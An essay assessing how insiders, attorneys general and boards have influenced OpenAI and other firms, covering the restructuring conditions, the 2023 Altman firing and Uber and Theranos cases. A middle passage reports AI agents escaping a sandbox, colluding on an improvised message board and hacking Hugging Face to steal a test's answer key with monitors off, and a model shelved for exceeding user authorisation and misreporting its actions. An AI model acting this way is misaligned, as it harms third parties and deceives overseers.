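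The nonprofit's control of the corporation is also weaker than it sounds. Almost all the directors sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Shareholders with a two-thirds majority can remove directors they think care too much about the mission, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The rule that the mission comes first covers only safety and security. The campaign gives lobbying as an example of a decision where profit and the mission may conflict and the rule doesn't apply.

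In return, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became very rich. Its holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). In March 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. One billion dollars is well under 1% of its wealth, while a private foundation would have to spend about 5%.

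### Whether the attorneys general caused the change

The timing supports Delaware's claim that the two attorneys general prompted the May retreat. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review the previous autumn in response to news about OpenAI's plans. Bonta, California's attorney general, described an investigation of about a year and a half in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Both offices were working on the case well before the April letters. OpenAI also said when it retreated that it had made its decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both offices. It had a reason to flatter officials who would soon judge its next plan, but its account fits the dates.

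The letters can't have started either review. They may have shown the attorneys general that a tough line would be popular, or pointed their lawyers to weaknesses in the plan. The October conditions address many of the complaints in the letter of 12 May, but Jennings' office says it had the same main aims from the start of its review: priority for safety, nonprofit control and a fair price. The office also hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company, so it wasn't relying on volunteers for its analysis.

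OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk's lawsuit and from investors. The lawsuit, which was already under way, gave it a separate legal reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. Investors mostly wanted a more conventional company, so their pressure probably doesn't explain the retreat, though it may explain why OpenAI preferred a negotiated settlement to years in court.

The attorneys general have the strongest claim to credit for the October terms, because OpenAI had to accept them to avoid objections from the two states. Those terms are in the top grade on the scale of change.

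The attorneys general's contribution to the financial gain is less clear. The nonprofit's stake rose from a reported $30 billion to $130 billion, partly because OpenAI's valuation was rising. At October's valuation of about $500 billion, the 9–19% in the first plan would have been worth $45–95 billion, so the increase to 26% accounts for $35–85 billion of the final stake. Jennings had hired Moelis to examine the financial terms, so her office may deserve some of the credit for that increase, but OpenAI hasn't explained how it arrived at 26%.

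### Whether the conditions bind

The California memorandum is binding. San Francisco's Superior Court settles disputes under it, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. But it sets no penalties, and it applies only to the attorney general and the nonprofit, so an employee who sees a breach can only report it.

Some of the wording would also be hard to enforce. The corporation's own board decides whether its directors are independent. OpenAI must have "robust" governance guidelines, which could mean almost anything. The duty to consider only the mission may not clearly cover safety, because Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's filings and found that the company's current mission statement no longer mentions it. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, told Fortune that this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. An attorney general could answer that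 AGI can't benefit humanity unless it's safe, and Delaware describes the mission as including safe development, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that reading.

The states had the most leverage before the deal closed, when they could block it. Now they would have to sue OpenAI over a structure that investors have already paid for. They will regain some leverage if the stock market listing requires a change to the nonprofit's rights, because OpenAI would have to notify California first.

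Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed each of the 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated five as kept and eight as presumably kept, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated one as partly kept, three as potentially broken and one as uncertain, and two were not yet due. Whitmer was one of five authors, all from groups that had opposed the restructuring, so OpenAI might grade itself more generously. The eight presumptions are a problem whoever does the grading, because the public often has no way to check. For instance, the contract that gives the safety committee its approval rights is secret, and so is the content of OpenAI's meetings with the attorneys general.

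#### The second independent director

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have at least one director, besides the safety committee's chair, who sat only on the nonprofit's board. In early September it had no such director. It had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to its board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

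The anonymous *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) called this the bare minimum and raised the suspicion that it was a public relations move, since it followed weeks of criticism of OpenAI's safety record. That criticism may well explain why OpenAI chose someone like Christiano. The condition better explains why he sits on only one board, when the two directors appointed in July sit on both. Still, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now independent of the corporation's board.

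The condition is also worded differently in the two states. Delaware's version requires two directors who are not on the corporation's board, and Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies that. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano wasn't. But even the *Report Card* treats the condition as met, and it would be strange to complain that OpenAI had appointed a new safety expert instead of moving an existing director.

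#### Staff for oversight

The safety committee's directors are part-time, so they need staff who can read incident reports, question engineers and check what management tells them. In September the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

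Taylor was answering a question about safety research, and the nonprofit doesn't need to run experiments to oversee a company. The committee has also used its powers. Its chair testified that it had formally requested delays to two models. But the nonprofit's board has the final word on what resources it reasonably needs. If the nonprofit lacks staff, the board may never have asked for them, and the condition can do little unless the board uses it.

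#### Enforceable promises can be weaker

The assessment also gives a reason to doubt that enforceable promises are better. When California's SB 53 made published safety frameworks enforceable, OpenAI already had a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and the campaign found that the new document promises less than the Preparedness Framework.

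Under the older policy, OpenAI works with outsiders to evaluate models and test safeguards, while under the legally enforceable framework it "may solicit and obtain input". The older policy applies to models OpenAI uses internally, while the framework largely covers models it releases. The framework also lacks the older policy's commitment to stop further development once a model reaches a critical level of capability. A careful company lawyer would probably advise these changes, since promising less reduces the risk of a fine. The attorneys general avoided this problem in the restructuring by negotiating the text themselves.

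### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious test of the October conditions came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no internet connection.

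The campaign's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, describes a series of missed chances. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed this but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

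About 700 agents then took part in a weekend-long attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour were not running on these tests.

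Several of these choices look like the safety and security decisions for which OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, so the campaign rated that condition "potentially noncompliant". The incident is good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence of a breach, because people can misjudge a danger without thinking about shareholders. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need records of what the directors knew and discussed. The public doesn't know whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's best-known power, halting a release, is little use against a model that does its damage during testing, although the committee could have demanded better safeguards for the tests.

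### From letters to lawsuits

Other states reacted first. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, none from California or Delaware, wrote to Altman. They described the hack as an attempt to cheat on a safety test by stealing the answer key. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and ensure that no employee suffered for whistleblowing, and asked it to stop the hacking tests until it could show that it controlled them.

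These states have no special power over OpenAI's nonprofit, so they pointed to consumer protection and data privacy laws. Their warning about documents had the most force because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence. The force of the other demands depended on what the states were willing to do next.

On 18 August OpenAI announced new safeguards and said it would slow training while it updated its Preparedness Framework. It cited the incident and the hacking abilities of a forthcoming model as its reasons, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The letter may have added some pressure, but OpenAI already had plenty of reasons to act because its models had just broken into another firm. The demand about whistleblowers had no obvious effect, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, in a disputed decision.

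*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Six of those states had signed the August letter. But the lawsuits mainly concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and other users. On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

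California acted on the hack itself. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that Bonta had served the company with an investigative subpoena (a legal demand for information), which he made public on 1 October. On 16 November he sued both the corporation and the nonprofit.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also shows what an investigation can find out. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI would have had no duty to give a reporter that number.

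The same complaint is evidence that official power has limits. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet decided whether he is right, but if he is, even a state with subpoena power could not get the full list of incidents in time. OpenAI denies being secretive. In the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), its spokesman said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab has.

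Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, summarises the legal basis as unfair competition law and public nuisance, which covers harm to the public at large. Neither claim depends on the restructuring, so in the first big test of OpenAI's new structure, California built its case on laws that apply to any business. That may be because deception and hacking are easier to prove than a director's improper motives. Neither California nor Delaware is publicly known to have gone to court to enforce the 2025 conditions. The first annual report on the mission was due in late October 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it.

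Insiders supplied some of the material for the case. The complaint quotes a warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term", and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The same sentence appears in Christiano's statement on joining the board.

Whitmer is also one of the lawyers for four nonprofits that sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also relies on a general business law and describes incidents at several labs. Of the five companies, only OpenAI is controlled by a charity, so the charity-law power used to win the 20 concessions does not apply to the other four.

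## The case for acting through the board and internal channels

Every lab has a board, while most labs aren't subject to the charity law that California and Delaware used on OpenAI. Directors can demand an unreleased model's test results, question the engineers who ran the tests, and dismiss the chief executive without persuading a judge or an editor. Unlike reporters and petitioners, they also have a legal duty to act when the organisation goes wrong.

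The other attraction of using the board and internal channels is confidentiality. Safety complaints often concern things that nobody should publish, such as a gap in the defences around a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). An engineer can describe that gap in full to a director but not to a newspaper. A private objection also lets management correct a mistake without backing down in public, and the engineer can keep working with the same colleagues.

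All this assumes that bad news reaches the directors, that they are willing to act on it, and that everyone else goes along with their decision. The last assumption failed at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors acted on bad news but almost nobody went along with them.

### The complaints about Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

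Testimony in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed a long build-up to Altman's dismissal, which had looked sudden from outside. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes Sutskever's allegation that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever put his evidence into a 52-page document at the board's request. According to 97.9 WEVE, he had also discussed removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

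Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). In one example, which concerned safety, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

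Toner complained that management kept information from the directors. She testified that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to the Daily Journal.

Murati and Sutskever both went on to found AI companies that compete with OpenAI, so their accounts call for some caution. But Sutskever kept a financial stake in OpenAI and stood to lose money by damaging it. The witnesses also support one another on the general pattern. When Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury rejected Musk's claims as too late, so it never had to decide who was right.

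### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. The board's public statement gave only one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and included no examples. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day.

Investors and staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there.

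By Monday most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board, and the number of signatures soon passed 700. The signatories threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Murati signed first and Sutskever signed too, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as cited in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026).

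Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman didn't get his board seat back at first, and he accepted an outside investigation.

This ranked highest on the scale of change because different people now controlled the nonprofit. But the change went against the people who had complained. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats, and he kept his job.

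### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It accepted that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also concluded that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not prompted the decision to remove him.

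Murati's testimony makes that last finding harder to interpret. If Altman misled her about a safety review, a complaint about his honesty was also about safety. The finding can still be literally correct, because a board can dismiss someone for misleading colleagues about a review without believing the model was dangerous. Readers would need the underlying interviews to judge, but OpenAI released only the summary.

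When the review ended, Altman rejoined the board and three new directors joined. OpenAI also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The crisis clearly led to these procedural changes, but they were much less than the old board had wanted.

### Why the board lost

The directors clearly had the legal power to fire Altman. California Insider reports his testimony that the outgoing board fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board. He had earlier told a podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and had called this a governance failure. No court or shareholder vote overrode the directors, so they must have rehired him because of what would have happened to OpenAI if they had refused.

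Money was one reason for staff to want Altman back. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Their gains depended on the company surviving until the deal closed. Altman's removal put the deal in danger, and it went ahead after he returned.

This gives staff a motive but doesn't show that the motive decided the matter. Many of them presumably also liked Altman, feared for their projects or didn't want to be the only one on their team who hadn't signed. A purely financial explanation doesn't easily fit Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman even though his vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time, according to evidence unsealed before the trial. Republic World reports that a few days later, worried that the company could collapse, he voted to bring Altman back. With that much money at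 stake, it is hard to tell fear for the company from fear for the shares, and perhaps Sutskever himself couldn't.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave credible to the directors. The company had no seat on OpenAI's board and heard about the dismissal only shortly before the public did. But it supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, and its chief technology officer said publicly that it would match the pay of anyone who came over. Normally, 700 people who threaten to quit would each have to find a new job, and some would back down. Here they could move together, keep their salaries and probably go on working with much of the same technology. The letter also fits this explanation, since it circulated within hours of Nadella's announcement and named Microsoft as the destination.

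The directors prepared their case against Altman far better than they prepared for the week after his firing. WilmerHale found that they gave key stakeholders no advance notice, didn't let Altman respond to their concerns, and didn't expect the firing to destabilise the company. Their first interim chief executive joined the campaign to reinstate him. Nadella called the firing "amateur city" in his testimony, as quoted in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella had backed Altman, but Sutskever also faulted the process, admitting in a 2025 deposition that it was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

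The directors kept their plan to fire Altman secret because, as Toner later explained, they expected him to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. That is an understandable reason for not warning him, but it doesn't explain why they had so little ready to tell Microsoft and the staff once the decision was public.

The directors' silence after the announcement did a lot of damage. The signatories complained that the directors had never given them written evidence despite many requests, and Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to be candid about. Jurors in 2026 heard about the skipped safety review, the conflicting statements to executives and the ChatGPT launch, but staff had only one vague sentence to go on when they had to choose a side in 2023. The directors may have wanted to avoid a defamation suit or to protect Murati and Sutskever,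 who had supplied much of the evidence and still worked at OpenAI.

Publishing Sutskever's document on the Friday afternoon might have kept a few hundred people from signing the letter, or at least slowed them down, but the board would not necessarily have won. Murati and Sutskever already knew what the complaints were and both signed anyway, apparently because they decided that losing the company was worse than keeping Altman. Once nearly everyone was ready to go to Microsoft, the directors could win only by letting them leave.

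That wouldn't necessarily have broken the directors' duty, which was to the charity's mission and not to the company. The signatories reported with some horror that the directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". This is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

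The crisis also weakens the argument that internal channels are better because they are confidential. Secrecy protected the people who complained and stopped Altman from organising in advance, but it left the directors without supporters when they needed them.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Directors can delay a model without dismissing anyone. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that it became a board oversight committee that September, with authority to delay launches, and that Altman left it. The attorneys general later wrote the committee's powers into the conditions of OpenAI's restructuring.

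Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. On 12 May 2026 he testified that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information or data before its final review. Not For Private Gain notes that he reported no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is much better evidence than a company blog post, because he was under oath and described specific uses of the committee's power. But he had some interest in presenting the committee as effective, since OpenAI was defending itself against a claim that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The public also doesn't know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. They could have been three days for a missing test result or three months for a redesigned safeguard.

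Each delay changed a specific decision, apparently as a direct result of the committee's request. It is less clear what would have happened without the committee. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept. The testimony shows that directors can slow a launch, but not that a worried engineer can get them to do it, since there is no public sign that an employee's complaint led to either request.

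Staff can also accept a delay more easily than the loss of a chief executive. Releasing a model a few weeks late doesn't make their shares worthless, and a rival is unlikely to respond by offering jobs to everyone at the company.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been advertising as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

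Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave as reasons the model's worse results than its predecessor on two internal evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether a model stays within what the user has authorised, and the other whether it accurately reports what it has done. For example, a model asked to tidy one folder might delete files in three others and then report that it touched only the first. The two faults are much worse together, because the user has no reason to look for the damage.

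OpenAI has not said who made the decision, though Jain's public explanation makes clear that the safety team was involved. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Most likely, then, the safety team found the problem and senior management cancelled the launch. Nothing public shows that the Safety and Security Committee requested the cancellation, which can't be one of the two delays Kolter described because he testified more than four months earlier.

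There is a good case that the internal tests caused the cancellation, because OpenAI gave specific reasons and the decision was expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came a day before the company's annual developer event and that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. He considers the suspicion that OpenAI was trying to attract interest, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

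Outside pressure probably made caution more attractive. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, state attorneys general were demanding documents, and on the day of the announcement the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, that model had created fake identities and planted malicious code more often than earlier OpenAI models. A lab under less scrutiny might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning. But the best point in favour of internal authority is that OpenAI needed its own staff and tests to learn that this model was worse than the last one, and no reporter or attorney general had the results.

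Jackson approves of the decision but thinks it "incredibly worrying" that the choice was left to OpenAI. A company has a strong financial reason to release its best model, and a competitor with the same test results could choose differently. The public also has to trust OpenAI about later versions, which the company planned to build on the same base model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving the model's predecessor.

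One reader replied under the article that OpenAI created the model, so only OpenAI can decide not to release it. That is fair when the company wants to hold a model back, because outsiders don't need the power to block that decision. But Jackson worries about the opposite case, in which a company sees bad results and releases the model anyway.

In the two delays and the cancelled launch, management apparently agreed with the people raising concerns, so these cases show only that a lab's internal checks can work when its leaders want them to. The only well-documented attempt to use a lab's board against an unwilling chief executive was in November 2023.

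### Internal reporting channels

Employees who can't reach a director depend on whatever channel the company gives them, and the most important detail of that channel is who receives the reports. A complaint about a careless team can safely go to a senior manager, but a complaint about that manager or the chief executive needs to go to someone else.

OpenAI set up its hotline at the end of the WilmerHale review. In October 2024 the company published its Raising Concerns Policy, which explains how staff can report problems internally, including anonymously, and prohibits retaliation. Contractors can also use the hotline, although California's protection for reports of catastrophic danger does not cover them.

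Anthropic's channel is tied to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and securing its models. Under the October 2024 version, staff can anonymously report a breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The officer must tell the board about substantial breaches and overall trends. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to one or more directors, which is a sensible way to handle the conflict of interest. However, the channel covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no breach to report.

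Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's code of conduct, which offers a helpline and forbids retaliation against people who report violations of the code, company policy or the law. The code covers misconduct ranging from bribery to harassment, so an employee worried about a dangerous but lawful model may not be sure it applies.

Very little is public about how often insiders use these channels or what happens after they do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had fallen short of its own policy in a few minor ways, but it didn't say that an anonymous report had revealed them. It is unclear whether the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' messages before the Hugging Face attack used the hotline. If an anonymous channel of the kind California requires receives no reports, the lab may have no problems, or its staff may not trust the channel. Even a published yearly count of reports, investigations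 and resulting changes would help outsiders tell which is true.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner has described in detail what happened when he took a security concern to OpenAI's directors. He worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or most important research secrets.

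In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he first shared the memo with colleagues and a few senior managers. By his account, he sent it to a couple of board members after a serious security incident some weeks later, and they pressed management about security. He said that management was unhappy with him for going to the board and that HR gave him a formal warning for it.

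OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, alleging that he had leaked information. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him that he was being fired rather than warned again because of the security memo.

OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and disputed his description of the company's security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

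Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns but disagree about whether he was fired for it. The gap of several months between the memo and the dismissal is mild evidence for OpenAI, but the formal warning, if it was as he described, would be strong evidence for him. Neither side has published the warning. OpenAI may also have had another motive, since Aschenbrenner said he was among the few employees who hadn't signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

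The warning to Aschenbrenner matters even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss him later. As supporters of internal channels recommend, he kept his security concern inside the company and took it to the board, which is legally responsible for overseeing management. If a lab punishes an employee for doing this, others will learn to stay quiet or talk to a reporter instead.

It is also unclear whether the memo improved security. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board and its safety committee. The appointment could be a response to concerns like Aschenbrenner's, but a company worried about foreign spies had plenty of other reasons to choose him, and no public evidence connects it to the memo.

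## The case for combining routes: Uber, Theranos and Facebook

Courts, regulators and boards can force a lab to change course, but they often don't know that something is wrong, or have no pressing reason to deal with it. People who favour combining the routes think public criticism gives these bodies facts and makes it embarrassing for them to do nothing. They can then respond to the complaint with a decision that the organisation has to obey.

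The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made a version of this argument in a 1984 article about how the US Congress supervises government agencies. They contrasted "police patrols", in which legislators go looking for problems, with "fire alarms", in which citizens and interest groups complain and legislators respond. They thought legislators had good reasons to prefer fire alarms, which let them spend their time on problems that somebody cared about.

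Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research in 2021, takes a similar view in her work as an organiser. She went to the press and to Congress, but she told Hughes (2024), in *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen on the fallout from her decision*, that she had expected state attorneys general to be the quickest route to action in the US. Her nonprofit, Beyond the Screen, tries to build an "ecosystem of accountability" from lawyers, legislators, academics and concerned citizens. More recently she has been supporting whistleblowers at AI companies, according to Hinchliffe (2026), in *'The Social Reckoning' is Frances Haugen’s story, not Mark Zuckerberg’s*.

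Formal action can also give public critics new material. Haugen said little in her book about the role of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, because she lacked evidence. She learned more from the unredacted version of a lawsuit against the company, and by early 2024 she typically spent the first 15 minutes of her talks on the states' case.

Disputes in which insiders used several routes and something changed are easy to find, but it's hard to tell whether one route alone would have been enough.

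### Uber, 2017

Susan Fowler, an engineer at the ride-hailing company Uber, first complained internally. Tech Worker Handbook's *Susan Fowler* recounts that her manager made sexual advances over the company chat on her first day, and that she sent screenshots to human resources. The department replied that he was a "high performer" and that it wouldn't be fair to discipline him for a first offence. She left in December 2016.

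On 19 February 2017 Fowler described all this in a post on her personal website. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, answered the same day in a statement reproduced in MetaFilter's *Reflecting On One Very, Very Strange Year At Uber* (2017). He called what she described "abhorrent", said he was hearing of it for the first time, and ordered an urgent investigation. Within days Uber also hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law partner Tammy Albarran to examine its workplace.

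On 6 June Uber announced that it had dismissed more than 20 people after another law firm reviewed 215 complaints. A week later it published Holder's recommendations, which the board had adopted, and Kalanick went on leave.

The essay almost certainly caused the investigations. Uber did almost nothing when Fowler complained privately, then acted within hours when she published her complaint. This is unusually good evidence because the company and the complaint were the same both times, and the main difference was that the complaint had become public.

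Kalanick's departure is harder to attribute to her. On 20 June five investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, sent him a letter asking him to resign, and he did so that night. The letter, which Fortune (2019) reproduced from court evidence, mentioned the company's scandals and its lack of a qualified chief financial officer. The scandals that year also included a lawsuit by Google's sister company Waymo over stolen self-driving technology, reports that Uber used software to evade regulators, and a video of Kalanick berating an Uber driver.

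The board probably couldn't have removed Kalanick. Axios' *Uber after Travis* noted that he technically controlled the board as long as two allies, Garrett Camp and Ryan Graves, stayed loyal. The investors' letter had no legal force and wasn't meant for the public, so it wasn't clearly formal action or public criticism. It put pressure on him because the investors could, for example, start a public fight or withhold support when Uber next needed money if he refused.

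Kalanick kept his seat on the board, and on 10 August Benchmark sued him. It accused him of fraud and said he had broken a written promise to sign voting agreements that would give Uber an independent board. Other investors objected, and Fortune (2017) reported the next day that a group of them had asked Benchmark to give up its own role on the board. Benchmark then argued its case in a letter to Uber's staff, in which it also criticised the company's slow response to the Holder report (Marinova, 2017, *Read Benchmark’s Letter to Uber Employees*).

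In October the board agreed to abolish the shares that carried extra votes and to add independent directors, as part of a large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank. Benchmark dropped its suit when that deal closed in January 2018, before any court had ruled on the fraud claim. The board changes belong in the top grade because they altered who held power at Uber. Benchmark could bargain by offering to drop its suit, but everyone had a reason to settle because of SoftBank's money.

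If Fowler had published her essay but the investors had not acted, Uber would probably have carried out the same investigations, dismissed many of the same people and rewritten its personnel rules, with Kalanick still in charge. The investors might have moved against him without the essay, given everything else that happened that year. But ousting him was risky for them because, as Axios pointed out, founders may avoid venture capital firms known for ousting other founders. A damning outside inquiry made that risk easier to justify, and Uber would probably not have commissioned one if Fowler had stayed quiet.

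### Theranos, 2014 to 2018

Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, had better access to the board than almost any other insider, because his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was a director. He and his colleague Erika Cheung came to believe that Theranos's machines gave unreliable results and that the company was hiding this.

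The order of events matters here, because reporters and regulators were working on the company at the same time.

| Date | Step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | Tyler Shultz writes to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, and warns his grandfather. Under an alias, he also complains to New York's health department. | Holmes's deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sends a scathing reply, and Shultz resigns. His grandfather sides with Holmes. |
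| First half of 2015 | John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal investigates, with Shultz and Cheung among his sources. | Theranos's lawyers threaten both of them. |
| 25 August to 16 September 2015 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects Theranos. | Its inspectors record several violations. |
| September 2015 | Cheung complains to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories. | CMS inspectors arrive that month. |
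| October 2015 | The Journal publishes its first story. | Theranos denies it. |
| January 2016 | CMS tells Theranos that its laboratory puts patients in immediate danger. | Theranos gets ten days to respond. |
| March 2016 | CMS proposes to revoke the laboratory's certificate and ban Holmes and Balwani from the business for two years. | The pharmacy chain Walgreens ends its partnership with Theranos in June. |
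| July 2016 | CMS announces the sanctions. | Theranos closes its laboratories in October. |
| March to June 2018 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then federal prosecutors accuse Holmes and Balwani of fraud. | Theranos dissolves in September. |

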